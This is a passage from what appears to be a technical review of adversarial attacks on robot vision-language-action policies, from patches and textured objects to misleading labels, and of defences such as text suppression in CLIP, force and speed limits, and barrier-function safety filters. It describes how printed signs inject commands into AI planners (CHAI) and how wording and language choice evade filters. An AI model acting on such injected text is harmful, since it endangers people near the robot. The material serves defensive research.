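| EDPA, one patch per camera | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2 | 85.7 | 35.2 |
| EDPA, one patch per camera | π0 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 53.9 |
| OAPA, one patch on the table | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 49.3 |
| OAPA, one patch on the table | π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 24.3 |

Of the two policies with a second camera, π0 withstood EDPA better than OpenVLA-OFT but lost more under OAPA, 69 points compared with 47. Having a second camera therefore doesn't determine how well a policy resists patches. The comparison with random patches also supports this. OpenVLA lost about 53 points more under the optimised EDPA patch than under random noise, and OpenVLA-OFT lost about 51 more. OpenVLA's score couldn't drop any further, though, so its figure may understate the difference.

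OAPA's effectiveness depends heavily on where the patch is placed. π0 succeeded in 24.3% of rollouts when the patch lay under the target, but in 50% to 77% when the same patch was at one of three fixed spots on the table. One likely reason is that the wrist camera gets a close view of a patch under the target as the gripper approaches.

### Objects that mislead from every side

A flat patch is still vulnerable to a moving camera because it shrinks and distorts when viewed from the side. *Tex3D* (2026) notes this weakness in earlier patches against VLAs and instead wraps an adversarial texture around a 3D object.

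Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, compared a flat adversarial patch with a mustard bottle whose texture was optimised by the same procedure. They tested both on a small network, not a VLA, that used a wrist camera and had learned to move a gripper towards a soup can. Seen from nearly straight on, the patch made the robot miss the can in 77% of rollouts, and the bottle did so in 79%. At angles of 70° to 90°, the robot missed the can in 44.2% of rollouts with the patch and 56.6% with the bottle. The gap was wider for how often the robot was lured to the adversarial object itself, which at those angles happened in 10.6% of rollouts with the patch and 34.2% with the bottle.

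The bottle was optimised for a single camera, but it still caused a 78.9% failure rate on a robot with a stereo pair, compared with 81.1% in the original setup. Two cameras side by side have almost the same view, so this is a poor test of cameras in very different places. On a real Fetch robot, textured cubes and cylinders caused failure in 60% to 77% of trials. An object can therefore mislead a moving camera throughout an approach, so a defender can't count on a change of angle to stop the attack.

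### Dependence on the wrist view

A policy with two cameras may also depend almost entirely on one of them. *FoveaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 directs nearly all its image attention to the wrist view, so it can miss a target that the wrist camera doesn't show. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), hiding the external view lowers the overall score of policies with a wrist camera by 14 points but raises their score on the Spatial suite.

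The wrist view is useful when the external view is unreliable. The same paper quotes results for OpenVLA-OFT with the external camera moved to unfamiliar positions, where the policy succeeded in 56.4% of rollouts with its wrist camera and 10.4% without it. By analogy, a wrist camera should help against a poster visible only to the external camera, but much less against a patch beside the target.

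Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, tested 49 small policies with two cameras on seven LIBERO tasks. Blacking out the wrist image lowered success by 56.2 points. Shifting the target by 10 cm in the wrist image, while the external camera showed its true position, lowered success by 33.3 points.

The shift is the more interesting test because the policy often failed even though its other image contained the correct information. Jiang and colleagues explicitly don't extend their conclusions to VLAs, which are much larger and start from pretrained networks, but π0.5's attention suggests that some VLAs might behave similarly.

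### Comparing the views independently

A policy that takes two camera images learns during training how much to rely on each, and an attacker can exploit that weighting. Lu, Peng and colleagues define CertVLA for policies that take an external image, a wrist image and the joint state, but its test compares masked versions of the input and doesn't check whether the two images are consistent with each other.

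An independent comparison would use one program to estimate the target's position from the external image and another to estimate it from the wrist image. It would then use the camera calibration and joint angles to convert both estimates into the same coordinates, and raise an alarm if they were far apart. This requires both cameras to see the target, which they could about 90% of the time in Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO sample.

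Comparing the cameras' outputs would expose a patch that fools only one camera, but with only two cameras it wouldn't show which one to trust. It would also miss an attack that fools both in the same way. A sticker with the word "cup" can be legible from both positions, and the programs processing the two views would then agree on the wrong object.

Several researchers compare views during training instead. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a policy to produce the same action from different views of the same situation. This prepares the policy for a displaced camera, but the deployed system is unchanged and doesn't compare views while the robot runs.

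No published defence that compares separate camera views, depth or touch appears to have been tested on a VLA under attack. Wang, Xu and Li believe their defence is the first to use even the joint sensors for this purpose.

### Depth and touch

A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the scene, would be a natural addition to the consistency check because it would show that a printed phantom arm is as flat as the table it lies on. It wouldn't expose a real second arm or a textured bottle, because these have real shapes, or printed words, because a label is supposed to be flat. FoveaVLA uses a depth camera and succeeded in 70.8% of its rollouts without a wrist view, compared with 52.1% for π0.5 with one. But it uses depth to do tasks better and doesn't check the colour image against it.

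A printed patch also can't affect touch sensors on the fingers. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), policies with touch sensors and no wrist camera outperformed policies with wrist cameras and no touch sensors on contact-heavy tasks. Replacing the wrist camera with touch sensors would remove the view that OAPA probably exploits. The sensors were again an input to the policy, though, and they register nothing until the gripper makes contact. By then the arm may already have swung in the wrong direction, or the gripper may have closed on the wrong object.

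Attackers can also interfere with touch sensors. *PhantomTac* (2026) describes magnetic tags that alter the readings of magnetic touch sensors, and *Phantom Force* (2026) uses electromagnetic interference against fingertip sensors. *GhostTac* (2026), which also forges touch signals without contact, warns that combining sensors offers little protection when one of them dominates the decision, and that an attacker could blind the camera to make the robot rely on false touch readings. These attacks target touch sensors, not joint encoders, so they don't refute the assumption behind Wang, Xu and Li's method.

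*PhantomTac* proposes a cross-check in which the controller compares the touch reading with the load on the gripper's motor, the torque in the joints and the gripper's movement over a short period. If they disagreed for several readings in a row, the robot would ignore the touch sensor or switch to a cautious mode. Waiting for repeated disagreement should reduce false alarms, but the robot would keep acting on the false signal in the meantime.

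## Stopping printed words from steering the robot

A robot told to fetch the bottle labelled "salt" has to read the labels if the salt and sugar are in identical bottles, because nothing else visibly distinguishes them. But being able to read also means that printed words can mislead the robot.

Defences against adversarial patches don't work well against misleading text. Purifiers such as PAD search for pixels that look out of place, but a printed sticker looks much like the packaging around it. The check against the joint sensors would probably miss the sticker too. Even a perfect text detector wouldn't be enough, since most of the text in a kitchen is harmless and the robot needs some of it.

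Some false labels are easier to detect than others. If a sticker with the word "cup" is beside a bottle, a system that considers both the word and the bottle's shape could notice the conflict. Nothing in the picture would conflict with a "salt" sticker on the sugar bottle, so the robot would need other information to detect the error, such as a record of where it last put the salt.

Researchers disagree about whether a robot policy should be able to read printed words. Some try to suppress this ability inside the vision encoder, while others keep it but limit which of the robot's decisions the words can affect.

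### How a sticker becomes a movement

Iranmanesh and Liu's household experiments show what happens after a model misreads an object. Attacks with stickers succeeded in 40 of 59 simulated episodes. The robot was a modular system rather than an end-to-end VLA, with separate programs to detect objects, keep a map, plan a route and carry out the movements.

Without stickers, the wrong objects had CLIP similarity scores between 0.17 and 0.25 for the target's name, and the right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, so the experimenters accepted anything that scored at least 0.28. A sticker with the target's name scored about as high as the target, so raising the threshold to exclude the sticker would also have excluded the target.

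Once an object passed, the software never rechecked the label it had stored in its map. In several episodes the robot saw the sticker, explored for a few seconds, and came back for it. In 37 of the 40 successful attacks it picked up the sticker itself. In the other three it picked up a knife standing in front of the sticker.

The robot put the wrong object down at the destination in seven episodes. In the other 33 it carried the object there but failed to place it, as it also had without an attack. Limits on speed and force wouldn't have helped, because a robot can deliver the wrong object without exceeding them. The simulator probably made the attack easier, because it lets the robot pick up anything close enough without simulating contact. A real gripper might struggle with a flat sticker.

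Iranmanesh and Liu propose three changes to the software around CLIP, but they tested none of them:

- The robot stores a label only after confirming it from several angles or distances.
- A text detector flags any object whose image contains high-contrast print, and the robot then needs a second check before it stores the label.
- The robot classifies the object again immediately before gripping it.

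Classifying the object again may not help much, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked the object up, and CLIP would probably make the same mistake. Checking from several angles helps only if the text is hard to read from some of them. The text detector looks more useful, since the robot's original object detector doesn't respond to printed words and could provide the second check. The object detector could catch something wrongly classified as a "cup", but it couldn't tell salt from sugar.

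### Disabling the parts of CLIP that read

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe several early defences in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. One applies a learned transformation to CLIP's output. Another, PAINT, fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic attacks and then blends the new parameters with the originals.

Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix (2023) does not change CLIP's parameters. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and Defense-Prefix inserts a learned token just before the word "dog". Training adjusts this token until misleading text in the picture has less effect on the comparison. The method needs a list of class names, so it suits the household robot's CLIP module better than a VLA, which outputs movements without comparing the picture with such a list.

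In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP's vision encoder that recognize printed words. The encoder keeps one token for each square of the image, plus a class token that collects information from the whole image and becomes its summary. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the printed word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

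To find the heads responsible, they pasted text onto the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head the score

T = Σ_x ( attention on squares with text / attention on all squares )

where the sum runs over the photographs x, and "attention" means attention from the class token. A head with a high score spends much of its attention on text. *Dyslexify* then works as follows:

1. Rank all heads by T and start with the highest.
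2. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero, leaving its effect on the other tokens unchanged.
3. If this raises accuracy on images with misleading text, keep the head disabled. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move to the next head. Stop before the loss on clean images reaches one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that don't help.

The procedure involves no retraining and adds no computation afterwards. It disabled between 8 and 29 heads per model, at most about a tenth of the total. Hufe and colleagues tested five sizes of CLIP on ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, with the name of a wrong class printed on each picture. They also measured how often the model chose the right word from a short list when shown a picture of a word. The accuracies in per cent were:

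| CLIP model | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, *Dyslexify* | Attacked, text blurred | Reading, original | Reading, *Dyslexify* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

*Dyslexify* raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points, and no model lost more than 0.7 points on clean pictures. But accuracy on the reading test fell by 12 to 31 points. A developer who measured only clean and attacked accuracy would have missed this drop, just as the standard benchmark did not show the loss of colour in the spotlight experiments. Hufe and colleagues say their models are not suitable for applications that require reading text.

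Whether *Dyslexify* outperforms Defense-Prefix depends on the dataset. On ViT-L, *Dyslexify* did better on two sets of photographs with misleading sticky notes, by about nine and five points. On another set, Defense-Prefix reached 82.8% and *Dyslexify* reached 60.6%.

### Finding the reading heads without labels

*Dyslexify* needs labeled images because it measures accuracy after disabling each head. It also assumes that a head that attends to text passes on the text's content. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what each head passes on.

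They train a sparse dictionary for each head in the last fifth of the network, which breaks the head's output into many separate features. For each feature they collect the images that activate it most strongly and compute the Clarity Score, the average similarity between those images:

CS = average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs i ≠ j

Here e_i is CLIP's embedding of image i. The score is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, because its images resemble one another, and low for a feature that responds to lettering, because its images may share only some text. The method selects heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. At test time, it moves all of a selected head's attention from the image squares to the class token, so the head can't pass on text from the image.

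A gated version suppresses a head only when it is unusually active. Let φ be the size of the head's contribution for the current image, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of φ on images without text. The method suppresses the head if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Liu and colleagues choose θ by measuring accuracy on labelled images with misleading text, so the gated version isn't entirely label-free. Averaged over five CLIP models, their accuracies in per cent were:

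| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score, always on | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT consist largely of photographs of objects with misleading notes. For the last column, an image editor added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other kinds of text to ordinary pictures.

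The always-on version does best on most of these tests, but how much it lowers performance on clean inputs varies by model. The paper's abstract gives a loss of up to 1%, which fits the average, but the largest model lost 3.3 points. Gating reduced that loss to 0.4 points. The largest gain, 46.9 points, came from one model on the small Disentangling set.

For a robot, gating has a drawback that these numbers don't measure. It protects performance on pictures without text, but in the salt task the label itself could trigger the suppression just when the robot needs to read it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the loss of reading ability. They found that scrambled letters gave nearly the same ranking of heads as real words on the smallest model, so these heads seem to respond to lettering in general. Disabling them would probably affect accurate and misleading labels alike.

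### Keeping the text but limiting its influence

Blurring the text in the image protected CLIP better than *Dyslexify* at every model size in the table above. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred only the boxes it found. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas disabling heads is a one-time change.

Blurring also removes the salt label, but an operator can turn blurring off for a task that needs reading, whereas a permanent change to the encoder is hard to turn off. The switch could depend on the instruction. A robot told to fetch a cup can ignore all text, while a robot told to fetch the salt can first find the bottles by their shape and then read only their labels. The robot would then ignore the "cup" sticker beside a bottle, but it would still fail if somebody swapped the salt and sugar labels.

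*QuISE* (2026) takes a similar approach for vision-language models, editing content that is irrelevant to the question. It reports strong recovery from attacks on a range of models while preserving performance on clean inputs. Its central finding is that misleading text works mainly through its meaning and much less through its appearance, which favours checking the meaning of the words over looking for unusual lettering. It is unclear how well a relevance test would work on a robot, because the sticker in the household attack carried the name of the object the robot had to fetch, which made the text highly relevant to the instruction.

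*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) introduces an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture and, depending on the instruction, represents either the object or the text in it. When misleading words were added to ImageNet pictures, ordinary models classified only 48.3% correctly. Telling the new encoder to ignore text made it more robust. This would suit a robot that has to read in some tasks and not in others. However, the experiments used still pictures, and the robot would need a reliable way to choose the encoder's instruction.

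A defender could also run the policy twice, once with the text visible and once with it masked, and compare the movements. If they match, the text made no difference and the robot can proceed. If they differ, the text influenced the movement, but the defender still doesn't know whether it should have, because a false "cup" sticker and a genuine salt label could both change where the arm goes.

CertVLA compares masked images in this way and has the same difficulty. Its certificate covers small stickers as well as patches. But in the salt task, it would pair each mask that leaves the label visible with others that hide it. If the predicted movement then changed completely, as it might, CertVLA would reject the mask that leaves the label visible under its agreement rule. It could be left with only masks that hide the label, and the policy would have to guess which bottle to take.

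### Signs that contain commands

A robot can also treat printed text as an instruction. This matters most for systems with a planner, a model that views the scene and writes the next step for other software to carry out. The CHAI attack of Burbano and colleagues targets such planners with printed signs. In their test with a small robotic vehicle, another vehicle blocked the way, so the robot should have stopped. With a sign on the blocking vehicle, GPT-4o decided to proceed in 88% of cases, compared with 4% without one. The open model InternVL did so in 54% of cases with the sign and 17% without one.

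A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In a simulated drone landing, a sign with badly chosen words and optimised colours misled GPT-4o in 6.3% of cases, while one with well-chosen words and plain colours did so in 25.5%. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so attackers could easily avoid a filter that relies on a list of English commands.

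An instruction hierarchy is a more general defense. It ranks the sources a model may take commands from, for example the developer above the user, and excludes words in the camera image from those sources. The planner could still use a sign as information about the scene.

However, some of CHAI's signs worked because the models treated them as information about the scene. In the vehicle test, GPT-4o identified a collision risk in moving forward but treated the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that the way was safe. In a flight simulator, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted a drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. A planner that refuses commands from signs might still act on false information, whether it comes from a sign or a label on a bottle.

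Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its physical state, surroundings and mission. The vehicle could check the sign against a distance sensor, but the robot has no equally simple measurement for the salt.

They also consider accepting commands only from authenticated people. They think this works where the trusted people are known in advance, as in a household, but not on a public street, where a vehicle may have to obey a road worker holding a sign. Authentication therefore suits a robot arm in a home or factory better than the vehicles they studied, though it doesn't establish whether a label is true.

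The CHAI paper suggests defending against its attack by filtering the image and the planner's output, training models to resist visual commands, and developing provable methods like those for patches. It leaves all of these to future work, so it doesn't measure how much any defence would lower the attack's high success rates.

Some text does harm by slowing the robot down, without making it choose a wrong action. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, placed text in road scenes that made vision-language models write out very long chains of reasoning. Responses took up to 6.96 times as long, and up to 4.74 times as long with printed text. They suggest that the wording of successful triggers could guide a filter. A developer can also cap the length of the model's output to limit the delay. OpenVLA isn't exposed to this attack because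 it always produces seven tokens per movement.

### From CLIP to a VLA

Most of the encoder results above concern CLIP, but OpenVLA combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, which shares CLIP's weakness. The severity of this weakness varies widely between models. Iranmanesh and Liu cite a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, with losses ranging from 3 to 66 points across models.

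Methods that disable heads may not fully protect OpenVLA. *Dyslexify* protects only the class token, which is enough when CLIP classifies a picture. But OpenVLA's language model receives the tokens for the individual image squares, which can still carry information from the text. Hufe and colleagues warn of this problem for vision-language models in general.

Liu and colleagues' additional experiments show best how much protection is left. They adapted their method to Gemma-3, a vision-language model with a SigLIP encoder, by setting the output of the selected heads to zero. The 12-billion-parameter version answered 94.6% of questions about clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 46–50% with misleading text, depending on the difficulty, and the defence raised it by only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

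This small gain may not depend on which heads are disabled. In a separate run on Gemma-3, disabling randomly chosen heads worked about as well as disabling the selected ones on easy and medium questions, and worse only on hard ones. The choice of heads had mattered a great deal in CLIP, where random choices averaged between a 5-point loss and an 8-point gain under attack and lowered scores on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points.

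Results on other models were no better. Liu and colleagues gained 1 to 2 points on Qwen3-VL and essentially nothing on InternVL3.5. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) used a similar procedure to raise the accuracy of a smaller Qwen3-VL from 62.95% to 63.92%. These small gains give little reason to expect that disabling a few heads would protect OpenVLA, which processes images in much the same way as these models.

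DINOv2 may give OpenVLA some protection because it learned from images alone. When Liu and colleagues pasted the same few words onto many unrelated pictures, the words distorted their similarity measure in CLIP's embedding space but not in DINOv2's. This suggests that DINOv2 represents a printed word less by its meaning than CLIP does. But OpenVLA's language model receives features from both of its encoders, and it is unclear how much weight the model gives each when they conflict.

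A VLA might lose much of its ability to read while training on robot recordings if few of the tasks depend on labels. That would weaken the attack but also make the robot worse at fetching the salt by its label. Changing the encoder after training could also disrupt the arm's movements, because the rest of the policy learned to use the original features. A loss of less than one point in naming objects doesn't show that the robot can still place its gripper accurately.

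Blurring text should transfer most easily, because it works on the image and doesn't depend on the encoder. But it could reduce the performance of a policy never trained on blurred packaging, particularly if the text covers most of the object the robot has to grip.

No published work appears to have measured how a defence against scene text affects a VLA's success over complete rollouts. A useful experiment would include tasks in which the robot can ignore all text and tasks in which it has to choose between otherwise identical containers by their labels. It would compare a misleading sticker with a blank one and one with scrambled letters, to separate the effect of the word from that of covering part of the scene. It would also record which object the robot picked up, because a rollout can fail for many reasons unrelated to reading.

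## Limiting workspace, speed and force

Training, purification, sensor checks and protection against false labels are all meant to keep the policy's movements correct. Each can fail if an attacker finds a patch or a word that the defence can't handle. A developer can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the arm can do. Limits that keep the arm from reaching anyone's head or pressing hard enough to injure a hand still hold when an attack fools the policy.

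Li and colleagues make a strong version of this argument in their survey. They describe a slow loop that reasons about the scene roughly once a second and a fast loop that corrects movements about 100 times a second, and they conclude that the fast controllers provide "the absolute safeguards necessary for unpredictable physical interactions". But their fast loop combines two kinds of protection. Limits on position, speed and force need only the robot's joint sensors, while a filter that steers the arm around a vase needs the vase's position, usually from a camera.

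### Limits that need no camera

A workspace box is a region the arm may not leave. The controller computes the positions of the gripper and links from the joint angles and stops the arm at the boundary. Engineers can also limit the angle, speed and torque of each joint. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of the international standard ISO 10218-1 for industrial robots, covers mechanical, electromechanical and software limits on motion, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance.

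Stopping distance determines how much of the workspace the arm can use. Suppose the controller needs 0.1 seconds to react and then decelerates the arm at 5 m/s². At 1 m/s, the arm travels 10 cm before it starts to brake and another 10 cm while braking. At 0.25 m/s, it stops within about 3 cm, so it can work much closer to the boundary.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how the limits support one another. Position limits keep the arm away from a worker's head and neck. Speed limits give the force monitor enough time to stop the arm. Depending on the hazard, engineers may have to monitor individual joints as well as the tool, since the robot's elbow can leave the permitted workspace while the gripper stays inside it.

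DGUV also requires these limits to be safety functions of a specified reliability, which in practice means that a single fault must not disable them. Engineers measuring contact forces may not rely on any limit that doesn't qualify. Code that clips the policy's output would probably not qualify, because a fault in that program could remove the limit. A separate safety controller can enforce the limit whatever the policy's computer does.

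Compliant control limits how hard the arm pushes by making it behave like a damped spring. Li and colleagues give the formula

F = K (x_goal − x) − B v

where x is the arm's position, x_goal the position it is trying to reach, v its velocity, K the stiffness and B the damping. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, an arm that a person's hand has stopped 10 cm short of its goal pushes with 50 N. However, an attacked policy could keep moving the goal. At a distance of 28 cm the push reaches 140 N, so the controller also has to limit the distance or the force. In CompliantVLA, one of the systems in the survey, the stiffness depends on a model's interpretation of the task. A developer would need a fixed upper bound there too, in case an attack changes that interpretation.

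A contact stop halts the arm when the joint torques differ from those the planned movement should require. It shortens a push but may come too late to reduce the first peak in force during a collision, which the arm's momentum causes. An arm that stops while pressing a hand against the table may also keep the hand trapped there, so DGUV requires a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

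Some sensors can detect people without interpreting a picture. A light curtain stops the robot when anything interrupts its beams, and a laser scanner measures distances around the robot. It is not obvious how a printed patch could hide a person from either. But these sensors can't identify which object on the table the robot is allowed to touch.

The standard covers workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO excludes service robots and household products from the standard's scope. The developer of a kitchen robot could use the same kinds of limits, but would need to reconsider the numbers for children and frail people.

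### The force of a collision

The usual numbers come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. ISO moved most of its requirements into Part 2 of the revised standard in 2025. The specification limits the force on a trapped hand to 140 N and allows twice as much in a brief collision. It also has a simple model of the collision, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) uses to calculate the highest safe speed. Rearranged to give the force, it is

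F = v √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here v is the speed at impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, and μ is their reduced mass. The formula follows from assuming that all the energy of the relative motion, ½μv², goes into compressing a spring, which stores F²/2k.

The paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), which compares interpretations of the specification, lists an effective mass of 6.75 kg for the lightweight LWR arm. It models a hand as a 0.6 kg mass with a stiffness k of 75,000 N/m, which gives a reduced mass μ of 0.55 kg. Multiplying the arm's speed by √(μk), about 203 N·s/m, gives the force on a free hand. This force is about 51 N at 0.25 m/s and 203 N at 1 m/s, both below the 280 N limit.

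A hand trapped against a table can't move away. Its effective mass is then practically infinite, so μ equals the mass of the robot. The same calculation for three kinds of contact gives:

| Contact | Reduced mass (kg) | Force at 0.25 m/s (N) | Force at 1 m/s (N) | Limit for a brief peak (N) | Highest speed within the limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 0.55 | 51 | 203 | 280 | 1.38 |
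| Free back | 5.78 | 112 | 450 | 420 | 0.93 |
| Trapped hand | 6.75 | 178 | 712 | 280 | 0.39 |

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the force limits for the back of the hand as 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that. At 1 m/s, the force on a trapped hand is two and a half times the limit. At 0.25 m/s, the first peak is acceptable, but the arm still has to reduce the force afterwards.

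The speed limit therefore depends heavily on whether the arm could trap somebody. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) attributes some overly low speed limits to the assumption that clamping is always possible. If the arm were allowed to move faster whenever a camera saw no hand between it and the table, an attacker could raise the speed limit by hiding a hand from the camera. To keep the limit independent of perception, an engineer has to assume that clamping is possible or arrange the workspace so that nothing can get trapped.

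A heavy load on the robot arm increases the force on a person's hand mainly when the hand is trapped. Carrying 5 kg raises the calculated force by 32% on a trapped hand but by less than 2% on a free one. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this way of working.

The force limits for the head are 130 N for the skull and 65 N for the face, and they are no higher for brief contact. DGUV wants the layout of the workspace to rule out contact with the head, so protecting the head depends more on the robot's position limits than on its speed limit.

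The model is approximate. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two arms down onto a measuring device and found that impact forces varied by more than 100% across the workspace, but the specification's simple estimate of an arm's mass ignores the arm's pose. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative". Yet the comparison of interpretations found one that underestimated the force by more than 100 N for two arms in one position. Because the formula can err in either direction, DGUV asks engineers to measure the forces unless they already have reliable experience with those forces.

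The force limits are uncertain too, because they come from a survey of earlier literature. In later studies for DGUV, researchers tested impacts and pinches on more than 100 people, and the Fraunhofer IFF institute used the results to calculate proposed replacement limits. These uncertainties call for a safety margin, but an adversarial patch doesn't increase them.

### Control barrier functions

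An arm can stay inside its box, move slowly and still knock over a glass. To prevent this, many researchers put a safety filter based on a control barrier function between the policy and the motors. The function, h(x), assigns a number to the state x, which includes the positions of the arm and the obstacle. It is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when the state is unsafe. At each step the filter finds the action u that solves

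minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The first line selects the action closest to the one the policy produced. The second limits how fast h may fall, and this limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. The constant α determines how late the filter intervenes. If the policy's action already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a gripper is moving towards a wall and h is the gap between them. The constraint then limits the gripper's approach speed to α times the gap. With α = 10 per second, the limit is 1 m/s at 10 cm from the wall and 0.2 m/s at 2 cm.

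The policy outputs a velocity of 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.2 m/s along it. When the gripper is 10 cm from the wall, the filter allows this movement. At 2 cm, it reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because changing that would take the action further from the policy's output without making it safer. If the filter runs 20 times a second, each step closes at most half of the remaining gap, so the gripper approaches the wall but never touches it.

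If the wall is 5 cm closer than the filter's data indicate, the filter calculates a true gap of 2 cm as 7 cm and allows up to 0.7 m/s. Although it solves the optimisation correctly, the wrong distance makes it pass the policy's 0.5 m/s unchanged, and the gripper hits the wall within the next step.

An engineer can avoid this risk for a real wall by measuring the wall's position once during installation. The filter then needs only the joint angles and is as independent of the camera as a workspace box. It loses that independence when h includes obstacles the robot has to find for itself.

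### VLSA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe their system AEGIS as the first to combine control barrier functions with a VLA. It leaves the policy unchanged and works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the named object in the image and draws a box around it.
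3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the box into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The system encloses these points in the smallest possible ellipsoid and represents the gripper as another ellipsoid. The distance between the two serves as h.
5. The filter changes the policy's action as little as possible while keeping the ellipsoids apart. This optimisation takes about 0.36 ms.

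To test it, they built SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. It has 32 scenarios and 1,600 rollouts. The results for π0.5, in per cent, were:

| Suite | No collision, no filter | No collision, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
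| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

Task success rose on three suites because the arm, without the filter, often knocked an obstacle into its way or in front of the target. Success fell by eight points on the Long suite. Hu and colleagues note that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, and that the policy may then fail to recover.

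The benchmark's standard test counts a rollout as having a collision if the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, so the 31% of rollouts with a collision include some light touches.

### Whole arms and moving hazards

AEGIS protects only the gripper and typically locates the obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the slow vision-language model so that their filter could follow moving obstacles. They found that one attention head in π0.5 reliably attends to the object the policy is about to approach. Their system, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most attention, KNOWS treats them all as obstacles. If the filter can't find a safe action, the robot makes an emergency stop.

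In rollouts with a moving obstacle, a filter given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated allowed collisions 70.8% of the time. KNOWS reduced this to 26.9%. With stationary obstacles, the two performed similarly on most suites, though KNOWS did worse on the Long suite.

The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. It identifies and measures the hazard once, then tracks it by following points in the camera image. In tests, a small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 rollouts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without. Unlike KNOWS, this filter executes the policy's original action when it can't find a safe one.

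*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. It divides the workspace into small cells and marks each as free or occupied. It then calculates h by solving Poisson's equation over the free space, with h set to zero on every obstacle's surface. This makes h smooth and positive throughout the free space, whatever the obstacles' shapes. The filter applies the barrier constraint to many points on the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the space between those points.

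The filters' average results, in per cent, were:

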